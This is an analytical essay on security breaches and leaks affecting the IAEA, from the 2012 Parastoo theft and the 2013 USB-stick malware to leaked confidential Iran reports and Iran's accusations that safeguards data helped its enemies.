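### How a retired server can still expose data

Tudor described the machine as "an old server that was shut down some time ago", but shutting down a server does not remove copies that someone has already made. Her statement and Amano's leave the order of events unclear. The simplest reading is that the intruders copied the data while the server was running and the agency shut it down afterwards. This fits Tudor's remark about the earlier work on a vulnerability, since there is little reason to repair a server that is already off.

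Lewis gave a different account, writing that Parastoo had "somehow acquired an old IAEA server" and that it "was not wiped clean of data". The IAEA did not say this, and he gave no source for it, but it is possible, because turning off a computer leaves the contents of its disk intact. Unless someone has encrypted the disk, a person who finds it in a storeroom or buys it second-hand can read the files.

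A server described as retired may also still be connected, because staff moved their work to a new machine and kept the old one running in case they had forgotten something. Nobody installs security updates on it or reads its logs any more, so it becomes easier to break into and an intruder is less likely to be noticed. It may store passwords that still work elsewhere. An intruder could use one to get into the replacement server, which is one way Parastoo's claim about a new server could have been true.

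To retire a server safely, an organisation therefore has to disconnect it, destroy or wipe the disks, track down the backups and cancel every password and key the machine held. It can easily miss a step, particularly when nobody considers the system sensitive. Contact details also stay useful long after the project that collected them has ended, because a scientist may keep the same email address for a whole career.

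### What a contact list makes possible

Many of the addresses were probably on university websites already, but the list also showed that each person worked with the IAEA and who their likely colleagues were. An attacker could use this for phishing, which means tricking people into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. A physicist may well ignore a message from a stranger, but is much more likely to open the agenda for a data meeting in Vienna if it seems to come from someone else on the list. Once inside that physicist's account, the attacker can write from a genuine address to IAEA staff who know secrets, even if the physicist knows none.

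A list of atomic-data specialists would be of little use to an intelligence service looking for recruits. Inspectors would be far more valuable, because they enter nuclear plants and carry notes and equipment. They had reason to worry before Parastoo appeared. Spak (2011), in *UN Nuclear Experts*, summarises an Associated Press report that some of the agency's top experts thought Iranians had hacked phones and laptops left unattended during an inspection trip.

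Parastoo used the stolen details for intimidation. Its phrase "motorbike & magnet bomb" would have been easy to understand in 2012, because attackers on motorcycles had killed Iranian nuclear scientists by attaching magnetic bombs to their cars. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of exposing the scientists' identities. Israel blamed Iran for a series of attempts on Israeli officials abroad, including one with a magnetic bomb in New Delhi.

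Parastoo threatened to release data if the assassinations continued. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, took this to mean more personal information about the experts. Parastoo did not say that it would kill anyone, but the same statement called the experts potential partners in crime and promised to reveal where they were, so a frightened reader could easily have seen it as a threat to their lives. Lewis observed that it made no sense to threaten "a Chinese guy who builds databases" over Israel's weapons, especially when Iran could use those databases too.

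There is no public sign that Parastoo published the experts' whereabouts or that anyone on the list came to harm.

### How serious the theft was

Based on the confirmed facts, the IAEA did not break its main confidentiality duties. No evidence suggests that an employee disclosed the list, which the Statute would forbid. The duty to take "every precaution" did not apply, because no state had provided the experts' email addresses under a safeguards agreement. The theft exposed nothing that governments had declared to the agency, such as their uranium stocks.

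The opposing view is that the breach should be judged by the danger to the people whose details were stolen, rather than by whether confidential safeguards information leaked. A diplomat accredited to the agency told Reuters that the breach was "serious", though the diplomat understood that no confidential technical information was involved. The safeguards texts protect states' secrets but offer little to a scientist whose name and address appear in a threatening message, even though that scientist may face more danger than a state whose accounting records leak.

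The agency's statement shows that it suspected a weakness in the server before the intruders exploited it. Its specialists may have been diligent but unlucky, or too slow. If the server had held safeguards information, states would have been entitled to ask which was true.

States also had to take the agency's word for what had been stolen. Amano gave his assurance before the investigation had ended, and the public statements did not explain how investigators had ruled out a wider theft. Bitdefender's *UN atomic agency found malware on computers* reports that the IAEA gave a similar assurance after malware infected some of its computers in 2013.

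The legal view is correct but incomplete. The theft was a much smaller failure than the loss of inspection questions to Iran, but it could still harm the IAEA's work. The agency depends on outside experts, who may decline its next invitation if they think working with it will expose their contact details to hackers.

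## The 2013 malware on IAEA computers and the risk from portable devices

In October 2013, eleven months after Parastoo published the experts' contact details, the IAEA told its member states that malware had infected some of its computers in shared areas of its Vienna headquarters. The agency believed that the malware had taken data from visitors' USB sticks, but said that its own network was unaffected. That may well be true, but the visitors probably included diplomats who receive the agency's confidential reports, and some may have had those reports on their sticks.

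The agency reported the infection in a brief confidential note on 21 October. Reuters had seen the note by the next day, and Trend's *Malware infected some U.N. nuclear agency computers* (2013) carries the Reuters story. An internal investigation had concluded that the infection occurred "during past months". The agency thought some visitors had lost data during that September's Board meeting and General Conference, which bring delegations from around the world to the building. It did not believe that the malware had infected the USB sticks or that they could spread it.

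The agency's spokesman, Serge Gas, then confirmed the infection publicly. AFP's *UN atomic agency suffers 'malware' attack* (2013) quotes him as saying, "No data from the IAEA network has been affected". The confidential note was slightly more cautious, saying that the investigation "indicates" this. The note's wording is probably more accurate, because investigators who find no trace of theft can rarely prove that an intruder took nothing.

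### How a computer can copy a USB stick without infecting it

Malware that steals data from USB sticks usually infects them too, so they carry it to the next computer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Nuclear Agency Computers Infected with Malware*, independent security researcher Graham Cluley found the agency's description unusual for this reason.

The copying is simple. The malware first has to get onto the shared computer, perhaps through a harmful email attachment or an infected USB stick, and then runs in the background. When someone plugs in a stick, the operating system makes its files available to programs on the computer, including the malware. The malware lists the files, perhaps selects the documents, and copies them to a hidden folder. It can send them to its operator over the internet or keep them until someone collects them. Because it never has to write anything to the stick,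 a delegate who only wanted to print one page could have every file on the stick copied without noticing.

The usual precautions do little against this. A virus scan of the stick afterwards finds nothing, because the malware leaves nothing on it. A write-protection switch stops a computer from changing the files but not from reading them. Encryption protects a lost stick, but its owner has to unlock it to print a document, and the malware can then read the files too. A stick that holds only the document to be printed would be safer.

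Malware that does not spread is also harder to discover. If it had infected the delegates' sticks, they would have carried it to foreign ministries around the world, any of which might have detected it and traced it back to Vienna. Cluley suggested that the operator had kept it from spreading to avoid detection. In his own article, *Danger USB! Malware infects UN Nuclear Agency computers*, he said his "hunch" was that the attack was aimed at the people who used the shared computers. He pointed out that they could have lost sensitive files even if they had been careful not to save them on those machines.

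Cluley also wondered whether the infected machine was attached to a printer or scanner, or was a "sheepdip" computer, which an organisation uses to check incoming USB sticks for malware before allowing them on its network. If it was a sheepdip, visitors would have plugged their sticks into the infected machine because the agency's own security rule required it. These are informed guesses, based on a few sentences in the press.

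Delegates were the likely victims, even if nobody had targeted them, because IAEA employees generally have their own computers, while a diplomat attending a meeting may need a shared one to print a speech or edit a draft resolution.

### What the visitors may have lost

A delegate's USB stick could hold instructions from their government, notes of private conversations or a negotiating position kept from other delegations. It could also hold the Director General's latest confidential report on Iran, which member states can download from GovAtom. If the malware copied such a report from a stick, Gas's statement would still be true, because the data would not have come from the IAEA's network. His statement therefore did not rule out the loss of safeguards information.

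It is also unclear who would have been responsible. The agency's confidentiality rules do not bind diplomats, so a delegate's government had to protect its own copy of a report. But the IAEA provided and operated the infected computers at its headquarters, so delegates could reasonably have assumed they were safe.

The IAEA has not publicly identified the malware or explained how it got onto the computers. It also did not say how many computers and USB sticks were affected, which delegations had lost files, what the files contained or who had received them. Researchers often link an attack to a known group by comparing the malware's code with earlier malware, but they could not do this without a sample.

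Infosecurity Magazine said that Parastoo or another Iranian group was probably responsible, mainly because Parastoo had attacked the agency the year before. The earlier attack is weak evidence. Iran had a motive, since the agency was investigating its nuclear work, but many other governments would also have liked to read their rivals' instructions before a vote.

### Inspectors' phones and laptops in Iran

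Two years earlier, in May 2011, George Jahn reported in the Associated Press article *Diplomats* (2011) that the IAEA was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with its inspectors' phones and laptops.

Jahn's main source, an unnamed diplomat from an IAEA member state, said that inspectors had reported "unusual events" in the first three months of 2011, ranging from cases where something had certainly happened to "suppositions". Two other senior diplomats confirmed the essence of this but knew no more.

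Inspectors could not take their phones into Iran's enrichment plants and other nuclear sites. An agency official told Jahn that they left the phones in seamless paper envelopes, which they sealed and wrote across. They locked laptops in bags or sealed them in the same way, but sometimes left them in hotel rooms at the end of the day. Diplomats thought the tampering had most likely happened while security guards were looking after the devices, according to Stewart (2011), in *Nuclear watchdog fears Iran may have hacked into laptops*.

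A sealed envelope can show the inspector that someone has opened it, but it cannot stop them from doing so. Even then, it works only if the intruder cannot reseal it or copy the handwriting onto a new one. Jahn's main source said the Iranians had found ways around the precautions, but the source could not say how.

Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's work on Iran until the previous year, doubted that a thief would learn much directly. He told the Associated Press that the laptops were encrypted and the phones held little sensitive material. He thought the purpose might have been to plant spyware, which could infect other computers when the inspector reconnected the device in Vienna. He compared this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that had affected centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and that Iran blamed on the United States and Israel.

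Encryption does not fully protect a laptop that an intruder can handle in private. An intruder who cannot read the disk can still, on some machines, alter the password-entry software. When the inspector next enters the password, the altered software records it and can install spyware once the disk is unlocked. An organisation may therefore have to stop using a laptop after suspected tampering, even if nobody has decrypted a file.

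The IAEA's spokeswoman declined to comment. Amano would not confirm an investigation, though he said inspections should proceed "without any disturbance" from the inspected country. When the Associated Press called Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, a woman who answered his phone said he did not wish to give interviews, before the reporter had mentioned the accusation.

Neither a later reply from Iran nor any result of the investigation seems to have become public, so the tampering remains an allegation by anonymous diplomats. The account of how inspectors protected their devices is detailed and plausible, but nothing published shows that anyone took data or installed spyware.

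### The protection the agency described later

The IAEA had told its Board in 2014 about encryption and separate networks. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) adds that the agency's Department of Safeguards was running a "secure IT environment", with a tool for managing who could see which safeguards information. The department had finished modernising its safeguards software in May 2018, but staff were still preparing to move some databases used to evaluate measurements into the secure environment.

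The report also describes changes that would help with the problem raised in 2011. The head of the department set up a working group on information security in the field, and the introductory course for inspectors gained a module on the subject. Travelling staff had a lot to protect. In 2018, inspectors and other staff spent about 13,600 days on field verification, including travel and rest, and inspectors and technicians hand-carried about 4,500 pieces of equipment.

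One way to reduce this risk is to carry less data. By the end of 2018, the IAEA was receiving 1,102 data streams remotely from cameras, electronic seals and other instruments at 137 facilities. Inspectors did not have to collect that data in person, so they carried less that could be stolen from a bag or hotel room. The agency instead had to protect the transmissions and the systems in Vienna that received them.

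Staff who worked with safeguards information, including those from other departments, could take classroom training in how to classify and handle it, followed by an online refresher course. The agency also ran phishing tests, sending its own staff fake phishing messages to see who fell for them, and made it easier to report suspicious emails. It introduced new procedures for physical security incidents and worked more closely with the security service of the UN Office at Vienna.

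These are sensible measures, but most of them protect the department's own staff and systems. They might not have protected a delegate who plugged a USB stick into a shared computer in 2013. To protect delegates, the agency would have to secure or remove the shared computers, and governments would have to control which devices their delegates carried.

The report also makes it hard to judge how well the measures worked. It gives no results for the phishing tests. The department opened 74 internal reports on "quality, radiological and industrial safety, and security events" in 2018 and closed 11 during the year, but the published total does not separate security breaches from laboratory paperwork errors. The three internal quality audits the report describes concerned laboratories, not computer security.

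The spending figures don't help either. The agency spent €138.6 million of its regular budget on nuclear verification that year, but it grouped security with general management and quality control. It spent another €3.9 million of voluntary contributions on information and communication technology, without saying how much of this went to protection.

### Attempted intrusions since 2013

The best-documented later attempt was by Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korea's main intelligence service. A UN panel of experts found that it had phished the IAEA by luring people to fake websites that asked for their personal information, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Cho's *UN "North Korean hacker group 'Kimsuky' hacks IAEA and KAI"*. Security Magazine's *Kimsuky APT continues to target South Korean government* identifies one target as an IAEA nuclear security officer.

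It is unclear whether the attempt succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency and South Korean defense contractor* (2022) counts the officer among the "victims" but does not say whether Kimsuky obtained a password or any data. At the IAEA, safeguards and nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from thieves and saboteurs, are handled by different departments, so the officer's account would probably have been more useful for impersonating a colleague than for reading safeguards files.

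North Korea had an obvious reason to try. The IAEA had no inspectors there in 2018 but was buying satellite images of the country, and the North Korean government would presumably have liked to know what analysts in Vienna could see.

Hackers also broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, starting in July 2019. The UN confirmed the attack in January 2020, after the news organisation The New Humanitarian obtained a confidential report about it. RFE/RL reported that the UN acknowledged the hackers had exposed lists of user accounts but said they had obtained no sensitive information. According to Inquirer Technology's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack*, the hackers compromised the system that manages users' permissions at the UN Office at Vienna, and a security expert who viewed the report thought the attack looked like espionage. The office is separate from the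 IAEA, although they share a headquarters complex, so the attack is not evidence that anyone entered the agency's network.

The IAEA does not appear to have publicly confirmed another intrusion into its own systems between 2013 and late 2026. This is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders have generally learned of such incidents from other sources first. Parastoo itself announced the 2012 theft, anonymous diplomats described the suspected tampering in Iran, and Reuters learned of the 2013 malware from a confidential note. If the agency had discovered a later breach and nobody had disclosed it, the public record would probably look the same.

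## Confidential IAEA reports in the press

Several times a year, the Director General sends governments a confidential report on Iran. News agencies can get it without hacking, and they often quote it the same day. Iran has protested since at least 2005. It has a good legal argument about who receives the reports and whether the Board may publish them, but a weak one about how much detail they contain.

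### How a report travels

The IAEA distributed its report of 27 February 2026, GOV/2026/8, in the usual way. In November 2025 the Board had asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, to report on Iran before every quarterly meeting. According to the report, the Board wanted the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. The Secretariat marked the document "For official use only" and sent it to member states on a Friday, ahead of a Board meeting the following week. It reported to the UN Security Council in parallel.

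Member states read such documents on GovAtom, the agency's restricted website. According to the IAEA's *GovAtom* page, accounts are open to members of the Board, staff at every member state's mission in Vienna, and officials in national authorities. The mission signs and stamps a registration form for each user. When a user leaves the job, someone is supposed to submit another form to close the account.

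Reuters quoted the confidential IAEA report GOV/2026/8 on the day it went out, in a story carried by the Cyprus Mail. The Associated Press and AFP had also seen the report by then, as AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* and Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify* (2026) show. Readers learned that Iran had held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. They also learned that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored such material. According to Reuters, this was the first IAEA report to confirm that the material had been stored there.

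The Board lifted the restriction on 4 March, five days after the leak put the contents in the press. The gap was six days for the next report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and ten days for a report of November 2011, which the IAEA (2011) later published. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) was online before 11:30 a.m. Vienna time on 13 November 2026, the same day the agency circulated the report it quotes.

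Reporters know when to ask for the reports because the IAEA circulates them shortly before scheduled meetings. In 2010 it also announced on its website that it had circulated new reports on Iran and Syria. The number of readers also makes a leak likely. If 1,000 people can open a report and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

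Leaks follow political incentives. A government that wants more pressure on Iran benefits from headlines before the Board meets, and a diplomat who shares the report is hard to identify among so many readers. News agencies usually write only that they have "seen" a report, which protects the person who showed it to them.

### Iran's complaints in 2005 and 2021

Iran set out an early version of its case in a document published as INFCIRC/657, the IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran wrote that confidential reports had "always" reached the Western media before the Board met, and that highly confidential information about military sites had also leaked. It asked the agency to consider the danger of armed attack by Israel or by opposition groups, and argued that these security concerns should count when inspectors repeatedly asked to visit military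 sites.

The best example in the document concerns a provisional finding. In 2003, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, in a pilot plant that could not have produced them. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. It also said the sampling results went to the media immediately, while the analysis was still at an early stage. The unexplained particles had fuelled suspicion for two years when the Director General concluded that the evidence tended, "on balance", to support Iran's explanation for most of the contamination.

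Iran raised the issue again in late 2020, after Reuters quoted a confidential report on its plans to install more advanced centrifuges at Natanz. Its ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, promised legal action. He blamed the leak on the amount of detail in the reports and the way the agency distributed them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* (2020) adds that he considered even the letters between Iran and the agency confidential.

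Two months later he put the complaint in a letter to Grossi, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954. He wrote that GovAtom had more than 1,000 users, including people who had left their missions but still had working accounts. The agency has not confirmed the figure. His claim about old accounts is plausible, because the agency relies on a form to learn that someone has left, and missions have little reason to submit it quickly.

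Gharibabadi also objected that the agency was disclosing nuclear material "in gram quantities", along with details of how Iran built and operated its plants. He said the Board was publishing the reports without Iran's consent, and that the Security Council released its copies before the Board had agreed to publication. Security Council Report's *UN IAEA Documents* offers some support for the last claim, as it lists a Council document dated 19 November 2012 that contains an IAEA report from three days earlier.

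His last complaint was about former officials who speak publicly. He named only Olli Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, and asked the agency to investigate him and to check whether former staff could still use GovAtom. The letter does not identify anything confidential that Heinonen disclosed, so this remains an allegation. Former staff may comment on reports that the Board has released, so they can say more as the Board releases more reports. However, the staff regulations still apply to anything the agency has never published. The former official who told The Wall Street Journal that the IAEA papers from Iran's archive were genuine may have broken those regulations, even though the information was useful to the public.

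### What Iran asked for, and the reply

The letter proposed 13 remedies. The main ones were:

- leave detailed results out of reports and technical briefings, and stamp every report on Iran "confidential"
- publish a report only with Iran's prior consent
- stop relying on GovAtom, and send reports only to members of the Board
- secure the copies that go to the Security Council
- remind member states of their duty to protect the reports, and investigate violations
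- create a procedure for complaints against current and former staff
- consider a Confidentiality Commission to monitor the rules, settle disputes and recommend improvements.

Limiting the reports to the Board would shrink the readership considerably but probably not stop the leaks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which have pushed hardest for action against Iran, would still receive them.

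An independent commission to handle suspected leaks is the most promising idea. A state that suspects a leak now has to complain to the Secretariat, which may itself be the source. South Korea suggested such a commission during the Additional Protocol talks in the 1990s, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has one. A commission could check how many old accounts were open and whether a document had left the Secretariat before governments received it, though it could not force a newspaper to name its source.

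The Secretariat does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its clearest statement about leaks came earlier, in 2016, and concerned a different document. Iran had written to the agency about a possible leak of parts of its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2016) replied that it rejected "any statement implying that the Agency has leaked" the information. It did not say how it knew it was not the source, or whether it had investigated.

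Grossi has expressed some sympathy. During a visit to Tehran in March 2023, he said he was frustrated when confidential reports reached the press before their official release, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). Tasnim is an Iranian news agency, but the remark is believable because early leaks also make Grossi's job harder. The visit came shortly after Western media reported that inspectors had found uranium enriched to 84 per cent, close to weapons grade.

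### The Parchin draft of 2015

The leak of a draft inspection arrangement in August 2015 caused a different problem, because the IAEA could not correct the story while the arrangement was confidential. The draft concerned Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. In July 2015, as Iran concluded a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle questions about its past work. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin.

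The Associated Press obtained the draft while the US Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal. According to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*, the draft called for Iranian experts to collect soil samples, photographs and video at Parchin with Iranian equipment and pass them to the agency. Opponents of the deal concluded that Iran would be inspecting itself. Senator Lindsey Graham threatened to cut some of the agency's funding unless it showed the United States its agreements with Iran.

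Amano, still Director General, said he was "disturbed" by suggestions that the agency had handed its inspections over to Iran. He said the arrangement was technically sound but that he was legally obliged not to publish it. Outsiders therefore had to rely on either a leaked draft or his assurance, which they could not check.

Some people doubted that the draft was real because the text the Associated Press published called the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic of Iran. That would be a strange mistake in an official document, though it could have been a copying error. The Associated Press acknowledged that it had seen a draft, and reported that an official familiar with the final version thought the two were similar. Amano did not call the text a forgery, and neither did Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, in the protest that Worthy News quotes. Najafi said Iran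 would not accept "any kind of leakage of classified information by anyone", which would be an odd response to a fabricated document, although he may have been objecting to leaks in general.

At the inspection that September, Iranian staff took the samples without IAEA inspectors beside them, so the leaked draft was broadly accurate about who would do the sampling. Amano said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. The leak did not show whether the agency's checks were good enough. To judge that, an expert would have needed the full procedure, including how the agency chose the sampling points and confirmed that the footage was genuine.

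Nobody has publicly established who leaked the draft. Iran had a copy too, so the leaker need not have worked for the IAEA.

### Why the Board wants the details

The Board needs detailed reports because it has to judge from the facts of each case whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that the Board has never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and that the term does not appear in the safeguards agreements. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it referred to the country's failures "as detailed in" a report that Grossi had sent it less than two weeks earlier.

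The Board would lose information under Iran's preferred alternative. Gharibabadi cited a technical annex to Iran's safeguards agreement that allows the agency to publish amounts of nuclear material in "effective kilograms", together with a list of facilities. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, this unit is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 440.9 kg at 60 per cent comes to 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159 effective kilograms. Adding the less enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that enrichment plants use) listed in GOV/2026/8 brings the total to about 182.

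But 182 effective kilograms could also be 4.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, or 225 kg enriched to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. A governor who saw only the total could not tell which of these Iran had. The unit may be adequate for a public summary in a year without a crisis, but it would be almost useless to a Board trying to work out how close a state is to a bomb.

Supporters of publicity also argue that it puts pressure on states to comply. The press covered the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 the same day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described its concern about a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but still not let the agency inspect. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that six days later, at the Board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany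 accused Iran of "stonewalling". Those governments had the report anyway, so the publicity mattered mainly for voters, parliaments and undecided states.

There is little sign that this pressure has worked on Iran, which had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites by that November. Earlier in 2026, Reuters reported in a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat that Iran has typically retaliated against Board resolutions by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation.

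Iran's worry about armed attack deserves to be taken seriously. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again on 28 February 2026, the day after GOV/2026/8 described the tunnels at Isfahan. But nothing suggests that the report helped them. Diplomats had already told reporters that uranium was in the tunnels, the agency had used commercial satellite images, and the United States had been assembling forces for some time. Both attackers are also IAEA members whose missions can use GovAtom, so stopping leaks to the press would not keep the reports from the governments Iran fears most.

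### Testing Iran's reading of Article 5

The confidentiality article in Iran's safeguards agreement supports some of Iran's complaints, but it gives little support to the complaint that the agency's reports are too detailed. The article lets the agency give the Board "specific information" to the extent that the agency's task requires, and the Board has asked for the quantities and locations that Iran wants left out. The Board's request cannot change the agreement, but it is good evidence that the Board needs the information. Iran would have a stronger case if it objected to particular engineering details that have no bearing on compliance.

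Sending the reports to all of the agency's more than 170 member states is harder for it to defend, because the article mentions the Board and staff who need the information, not the wider membership. The Secretariat could point out that the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members as well as to the Security Council. That would help to justify telling every member about a violation, but it less clearly justifies sending every member each later report in full.

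Iran's argument is strongest on publication. The article allows the Board to publish "summarized information" on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree. GOV/2026/8 is 12 pages long and describes correspondence, facilities and satellite images, so it is hard to call it a summary of information on nuclear material. The Board released it even though Iran maintained that publication required its official consent.

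The IAEA could argue that the Board has released such reports for many years. Under treaty law, later practice can affect what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties agree on the interpretation. Iran, however, has objected to the handling of its information since at least 2005, and specifically to publication without its consent since 2021. The agency has not publicly explained its legal position, so it may have a stronger argument.

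The agency's rules do not bind the diplomats who leak reports early, but the agency itself must still take "every precaution". After two decades of complaints about such leaks, it is difficult to argue that a website with a large, loosely controlled list of users meets that standard.

In 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna also accused Grossi himself of an "unauthorized disclosure" for his public remarks about the location of Iran's nuclear material and facilities, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. If he was repeating what the Board had already published, the complaint is about the Board's decision to publish it.

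### The charge of 15 November 2026

Two days after the November report reached the press, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the early leaks on US and European pressure and called them a "structural and intentional flaw" in the agency's management, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) covers his press conference that day but does not mention the charge. It reports that he called the agency's reports one-sided and complained that the agency had acknowledged that the US and Israeli attacks disrupted its work in Iran but had not explicitly named them as the main cause.

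"Structural" is fair, because the agency keeps sending sensitive reports to a large group of people, some of whom have a political reason to share them. The leaks are also intentional in that somebody chooses to show each report to a reporter. But Baghaei seems to have meant that the agency's managers wanted the leaks, and neither news report gives any evidence for that. Grossi's comments in Tehran suggest otherwise, although a Director General would be unlikely to admit to arranging leaks.

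The November report also described a letter from Iran about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. In the letter, Iran stressed that the agency's work had to remain confidential and that nobody should disclose or exploit the information. The public knows about the letter because the Associated Press saw the confidential report.

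## Iran's claims that safeguards data reached hostile intelligence services

Since at least 2012, Iranian officials have said that the IAEA, or people inside it, helped Iran's enemies kill scientists and damage nuclear sites. Iran has published nothing that proves this. Some of what the agency knew may well have reached Israel or the United States, but both had other ways of getting it, most of which did not require a disloyal IAEA official.

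### The killing of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four scientists with reported links to Iran's nuclear programme. The last was Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. The week after his death, Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN, Eshagh Al-Habib, told the Security Council that he strongly suspected the killers had used information from UN bodies. He mentioned the IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists and the Council's sanctions lists, and said Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors.

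A blunter claim appeared on 10 June 2025, when TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* relayed a report by Fars, an Iranian news agency, that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Fars cited one unnamed source in Iranian intelligence.

The agency must have known some of the names, because inspectors deal with plant staff. But Ahmadi Roshan reportedly handled purchasing for Natanz, so an intelligence service that tracked Iran's imports could have found him through a supplier. His meeting with inspectors is weak evidence that the agency leaked his name, since most senior employees at Natanz had probably met them.

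The sanctions lists explain less than Al-Habib suggested. In March 2007 the Security Council publicly listed Fereydoun Abbasi, a physicist who was wounded in an attack in November 2010, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leader of the Amad Plan, who was assassinated in 2020. But none of the four men killed between 2010 and 2012 was on the lists, so their killers had another source.

The killers also needed more than names. To stick a bomb to a man's car on his way to work, they had to know where he lived, what he drove and when he left home. The IAEA has no reason to collect such details, so the attackers almost certainly had people watching in Tehran. A network that could watch people this closely could probably also find out who worked at Natanz.

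Iran's own courts have blamed an insider for exposing a scientist. In August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, who worked in its nuclear programme, after convicting him of giving Mossad information about a scientist whom Israel had killed that June. Outsiders cannot check the verdict, because Iran holds such trials largely in secret.

### Abbasi's saboteurs

Abbasi survived and became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. On 17 September 2012, he warned the IAEA's General Conference that "terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the Agency" and might be secretly making decisions there (Abbasi 2012, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi*).

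Abbasi's main example concerned Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. On 17 August, someone had used explosives to cut the power lines from the city of Qom to the plant. Losing power can wreck centrifuges, which spin at very high speed. Early the next morning, an IAEA inspector asked to conduct an unannounced inspection. Abbasi asked whether the visit was connected to the explosion, and who other than an IAEA inspector could get in so quickly to record the damage.

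A month later, Amano called the accusation "baseless" and said he had kept quiet because he had not wanted to "dignify" it, according to an AFP story in The Peninsula, *IAEA chief says Iran’s remarks baseless* (2012).

Abbasi's question deserved a fuller reply, but the timing could easily have been a coincidence. If inspectors made one unannounced visit a month, on random days, the chance of a visit on the day after any particular incident would be about 1 in 30. But Abbasi also mentioned an attack on the power lines to Natanz, the Stuxnet worm, sabotaged vacuum equipment and a device with explosives hidden inside. With ten such incidents, the chance that a visit followed at least one of them the next day would be 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or about 29 per cent. An inspector working for the saboteurs would also have taken a large risk by turning up so soon. The agency could have settled the matter by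 showing when it had planned the visit, but it does not appear to have done so.

Most of Abbasi's complaint concerned the agency's own reports rather than infiltrators. He said that after each act of sabotage the agency reported the number of centrifuges and the exact amount of enriched uranium "truthfully and with absolute honesty", and that saboteurs could then read the results. An attacker who compares the reports from before and after an operation can see whether it worked and, if it failed, try something else. Abbasi said he had asked Amano on 20 May 2012 to stop reporting in such detail, but that the latest report was even more precise.

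This is a real cost of the detail that the Board needs, and it would exist even if every member of staff were loyal.

### The Israeli documents of June 2025

The source in the same Fars report said Iranian agents had captured an archive of Israeli documents and found that the IAEA had been secretly passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. This claim would be the easiest to prove because, if it is true, Iran could publish one of the letters as it appeared in the Israeli files.

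The day before, Grossi had said that the material in the archive "seems to refer" to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. He said the agency had seen press reports but had received no official communication. He did not explain how he knew about Soreq, and he did not address the accusation about the letters, which Fars had not yet published.

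Iranian media released the first documents on 12 June, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance and the day before Israel attacked. The news agency Tasnim wrote that the documents showed Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Iran International is a London-based broadcaster that opposes the Iranian government.

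The most prominent document was a letter to Grossi from Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the agency. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates it to 10 May 2016 and describes it as a request for an "immediate meeting". Grossi was then an Argentine diplomat and did not become Director General of the IAEA until late 2019. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) points out that Zafary-Odiz was writing to him as chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate group of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls. The letter therefore cannot show that the head of the IAEA took orders from Israel.

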